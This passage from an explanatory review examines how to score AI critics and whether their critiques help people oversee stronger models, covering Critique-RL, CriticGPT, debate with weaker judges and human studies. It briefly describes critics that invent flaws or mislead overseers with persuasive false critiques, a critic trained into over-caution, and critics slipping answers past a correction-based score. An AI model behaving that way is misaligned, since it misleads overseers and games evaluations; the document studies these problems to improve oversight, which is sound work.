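Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, used this arrangement to train critics by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. They first trained a corrector to revise its answers in line with critiques, then kept it fixed. In their first experiments, on GSM8K, the critic earned a reward of 1 if the corrected answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, which is RealCritic's score for a single item. The critic became too cautious and encouraged the corrector to leave answers alone, so the corrector spoiled fewer right answers but fixed hardly any more wrong ones.

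The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for a repair and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive. Repairs increased, but breakages didn't fall much. Under both rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of solution, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Adding a reward for right verdicts fixed this. In the final method, the critic trains first on verdicts alone and then on corrected answers, with a smaller reward for the verdict and a penalty for changing too much from the first stage. On MATH, the smaller of the two main critics had a verdict accuracy of 82.8%, and the corrector got 48.6% of the problems right. The best rival method, which rewarded only corrected answers, reached 69.3% and 46.1%. *RefCritic* (2025) describes another training method that rewards both verdicts and successful corrections.

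Those figures matter for testing as well as training. The two critics differed by 13.5 points in verdict accuracy but only 2.5 points in corrected answers, so scoring them by corrections alone would have made them look similar. However, training exploits a score's weaknesses much more than a single test does, and RealCritic's critics were not trained on its score.

The rival method, CTRL, comes from Xie, Chen and colleagues' *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They also used a fixed corrector, but for programming problems, and reported repairs and breakages separately. The corrector, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.88% of a set of hard problems on its first attempt. The next table shows the results after one round of critique, with repairs and breakages as percentages of all problems.

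| Critic | Final accuracy | Repairs | Breakages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After the first stage of training | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After full training | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The first two critics have the same final accuracy, so that score alone doesn't show that the second leads to many more wrong answers being corrected and many more correct answers being made wrong.

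Xie and colleagues also found that critiques can give a stronger model useful information. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the same problems alone, 21.0% after its own critiques and 23.0% after critiques from the trained Qwen critic. GPT-4o made the corrections in both cases, so the two-point advantage over self-critique came from the critiques. The Qwen model was much worse than GPT-4o at solving these problems, so it probably wasn't just solving them and passing on the answers.

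### When a good critique doesn't help

Correction scoring can also underrate a good critique, because the corrector may ignore it or fail to carry it out. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, compared two ways for copies of one model to collaborate on 4,181 competition maths problems. In one, a reviewer sent comments to a separate solver. In the other, three equal partners discussed a shared answer, and all had to approve it.

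The separate reviewer's warnings of an error were correct 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the group discussion. But its useful critiques led the solver to change its answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the discussion, and the group solved more problems overall (89.2% against 85.2%). Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy. Putting the advice directly into the solver's working context helped somewhat.

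The quality of a correction also depends on the corrector's ability. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, studied critiques of writing, using language models to score both the critiques and the revised texts. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the corrector the same, the critiques got better ratings in all five comparisons, but the revised texts improved by at most an extra 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. When they kept the critiques the same and used a larger corrector, the extra improvement was 0.31 to 0.56 points.

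In one example, a large critic proposed redesigning a martial-arts story's symbolism, character motives, climax and ending together. Its critique was rated higher than a smaller critic's, but the corrector managed only isolated parts of the redesign, while it carried out most of the smaller critic's more local suggestions.

Kim and colleagues also ran the control that RealCritic lacks. They had the same corrector revise the same texts using different kinds of feedback, then measured the improvement on a 100-point scale.

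| Feedback given to the corrector | Improvement |
| --- | --- |
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic request to improve the text | +1.01 |
| A critique written for a different text | +0.55 |
| A critique of this text by an untrained 120B model | +1.49 |
| A critique of this text by their trained critic | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement with the best critic, and about two thirds with the untrained one, also happened without any critique. The rest is good evidence that specific critiques help, at least in writing and as judged by a model. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) gives some support for this in self-correction too, reporting that an explicit self-critique stage improved refinement in most of the settings tested.

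### A better test

These results suggest a fairly simple improvement to RealCritic. A fixed model, separate from the critics under test, would write all the corrections. For each problem p and proposed solution s, it would work once with the critic's critique c, once with a generic critique g, such as a request to check every step, and once with no critique. The value of the critique is then

value(c) = P(correct | p, s, c) − P(correct | p, s, g)

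where P is the chance that the corrector's final answer is right. The run without a critique shows how much a second attempt achieves by itself. Neither control depends on the critic, so researchers would need to run them only once for each corrector and could reuse the results for every critic.

The choice of corrector would affect the scores. A very strong corrector would re-solve most problems regardless of the critique, so a good critique could make little difference. A weak corrector might be unable to follow good advice. A sensible test would use at least two correctors of different strength and report their results separately.

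The test should also score the critic's verdict on whether each solution is right, because critics that lead to similar corrected answers can differ greatly in how well they tell right solutions from wrong ones. The results should list repairs (wrong answers made right) and breakages (right answers made wrong) separately, alongside the combined score, for the critique and both controls. If critiques cause more breakages than the generic request does, the critic is probably inventing faults.

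Even with a separate corrector, the critic can solve the problem itself and put the answer in its critique for the corrector to copy. Kim and colleagues told their critics not to rewrite the response. A maths version could similarly forbid final answers, or delete them before the corrector sees the critique. That would still leave hints in the working, so researchers would need to read a sample of the successful critiques, as the graduate students did for CriticBench.

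## What the score tells a human overseer

Scalable oversight, the aim behind SCRIT, needs critiques that help people judge answers they can't judge alone. The hope is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Someone who can't find the bug in a long program may still recognise it once a critic points to the line. Others had already proposed using AI to help people evaluate AI, and *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested the idea with written critiques.

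Researchers trained a model to critique short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article. Paid workers then listed all the faults they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques on screen. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries when they had the critiques, compared with 54% when they didn't.

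The extra flaws could have been false ones that the workers accepted too easily. To check, the researchers had some workers write summaries with a hidden flaw and later judge what the others had found. Workers with the model's critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, and those without found it 27% of the time. The share of valid criticisms was almost the same, 71% with help and 73% without. The gain of 18 points has a standard error of about seven, so its size is uncertain. The workers could also have found these flaws by reading the whole passage carefully, so the result is better evidence about flaws that people overlook than about flaws they couldn't understand unaided.

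Saunders and colleagues also compared their models' ability to tell good summaries from bad ones with their ability to explain the faults. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models, which may still have detected faults that their critiques left out. In RealCritic, a critic can use information missing from its critique to write the correction, but a person reading the critique doesn't have that information.

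### From a corrector to an overseer

*RealCritic* differs from an overseer's use of critiques in three ways. The most obvious is that it has an answer key, which an overseer lacks. An overseer who receives a critique and a corrected solution still has to decide whether to believe the original answer or the corrected one.

Another difference is that the critic in RealCritic uses its own critique, while a human overseer uses a model's critique and is often less skilled at the task. In the earlier example of the cube with square tunnels, the remark "the tunnels overlap" might be enough for a strong model to finish the calculation, but a person might need to know where they overlap and how much of each wall is missing.

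Finally, RealCritic doesn't penalize a critique for inventing a flaw if the final answer is still correct. Suppose the critique of the cube had also wrongly claimed that the six outer faces don't add up to 8,214, but the correction still reached 8,640. The critic would get full marks, but a person reading the critique would have to recheck the sum and might come to doubt a correct number.

For an overseer, the value of a critique is how much it improves the accuracy of their own verdict, v, on the solution:

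value to the overseer = P(v is right | p, s, c) − P(v is right | p, s)

As before, p is the problem, s the proposed solution and c the critique. The value is negative if the critique misleads the overseer more often than it helps. Researchers still need known answers to measure the value, but they can hide the answers from the overseer.

### CriticGPT and the cost of false alarms

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. To test it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors then compared critiques of the code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful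 it was overall.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes over each critique. But CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked much more often than they did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug and also more likely to include a false claim. The researchers could adjust this balance, but didn't know which setting would help people most.

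Contractors also edited critiques that CriticGPT had written. These teams of contractor and model covered many more of the serious problems than people alone, and about as many as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT but more than people alone. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, so they helped mainly by removing some of its false claims.

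These ratings describe the critiques, not how accurately people judged the code. Another test in the study comes closer to measuring people's accuracy. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably exposed many real faults, but persuasive false critiques could also have lowered some ratings.

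OpenAI's later code reviewer, which can search a whole codebase and run programs, puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. For Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the best comments are those that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is what a correct comment saves, C_check is the effort of checking a comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage if the comment is wrong. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth showing only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right.

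Trębacz and colleagues therefore let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. In the automated checks they use for training, they accept more false alarms to catch more bugs, because no person has to read each complaint. They report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that the programmers found many of the comments useful, though it doesn't prove that those comments were right.

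### Weaker models as critics and judges

A person might also critique a stronger model's answer and steer the model towards one the person couldn't produce. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, with a small model in the person's place. A strong model answered a question, the small model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

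| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Before critique | After critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition maths) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

Only the gain on IFEval is large. The gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The researchers did not have the strong model revise its answers without a critique, so some or all of the improvement could come from a second attempt. With 16 attempts per question, critiques raised the GPQA score from 83.8% to 90.4%, but this counts a question as solved if any of the 16 answers is right. An overseer without an answer key wouldn't know which answer to choose.

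Bad critiques lowered the strong model's score on GPQA. In one condition, the researchers reused critiques that had led the model to abandon a right answer, where such critiques were available. With four attempts per question, the model solved 68.2% of the questions, compared with 74.8% without a critique.

Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on weak critiques. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was right and the critique passed a separate check of its relevance and usefulness. They added the second check because a right answer can follow a critique that contributed nothing to it, which is also the main weakness of correction scoring. Training raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 GPQA questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The first check needs known answers, so this training method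 can't be used as it stands on problems without them.

An overseer more often has the opposite role, judging a stronger model's answer with help from a strong critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with weaker models as judges. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting separately as critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

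The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for spotting right answers and for spotting wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the answer themselves.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Macro-F1 gain with critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
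| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

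Elasky and colleagues say a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions or to rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

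If they are right, the critic's advantage over the judge is in its verdicts, so an overseer would want to know the critic's verdict score and how it compares with their own. Correction scoring does not provide that information.

### Tests with people

Results from model judges may not carry over to people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. When a single adviser argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

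Model judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The study included 507 people across five experiments, but the percentages for the main debate result fit a group of only 92. Even after the debate, these people did only moderately better than guessing. Still, the result suggests that people can benefit from seeing both sides. A critique gives them two sides to compare only when it disputes the solution.

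*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested another kind of help, showing people an AI model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. In the study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after talking to the model, and half of them also saw the arguments. The arguments didn't improve overall accuracy, though they did seem to help when the model was wrong. The participants were right 71% of the time, while the model's own first answers were right 75% of the time.

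In the second study, 106 people each worked through 48 such questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. They may have taken any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer.

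Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But their test of assistance was weak, because experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested points were likely to guide a non-expert well. The suggestions were also not critiques that named a specific flaw. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit their null results to the simple methods and settings they tested, and write that these results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

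Whether AI help works can depend on its form. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in sentences written by the Gemini model. Their AI fact-checker was more accurate overall than people (87.7% against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters), but less accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those sentences, the researchers compared nine kinds of AI help with no help.

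Showing people search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved their accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong.

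The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise relied on people who were shown evidence. It reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for people with no help. But in a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy.

A critique in RealCritic's format contains a verdict, reasons and a new answer, so it resembles the help that led people to rely too much on the AI. It might be better to show an overseer only the suspected step and the evidence against it. Nobody has tested this with RealCritic's critiques.

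### Using a RealCritic score

A low RealCritic score is a warning, especially if the critic turns many correct solutions into wrong ones, as GPT-4o did on MMLU-STEM. An overseer using GPT-4o's critiques on that benchmark could expect many false objections, and would have little reason to expect fewer on problems where nobody can check the answer. A low score is less worrying if the critic finds real flaws but can't repair them, because an overseer who only has to decide whether to reject a solution could still use its critiques.

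A high score shows that the critic often ends with the right answer, but not that it would help a person. If the critic is usually right, a person might do best by accepting its correction without reading the critique. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer, slightly more than either group achieved. But people who do this are no longer checking the AI's work, and they will accept its mistakes too.

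A high score also doesn't show that the critic would work on problems with no known answer. RealCritic's problems are short and each has one accepted answer, while a research plan or a large program can be flawed in many ways. Elasky and colleagues also used tasks with known answers, and they regard it as a hypothesis that their findings extend to such work.
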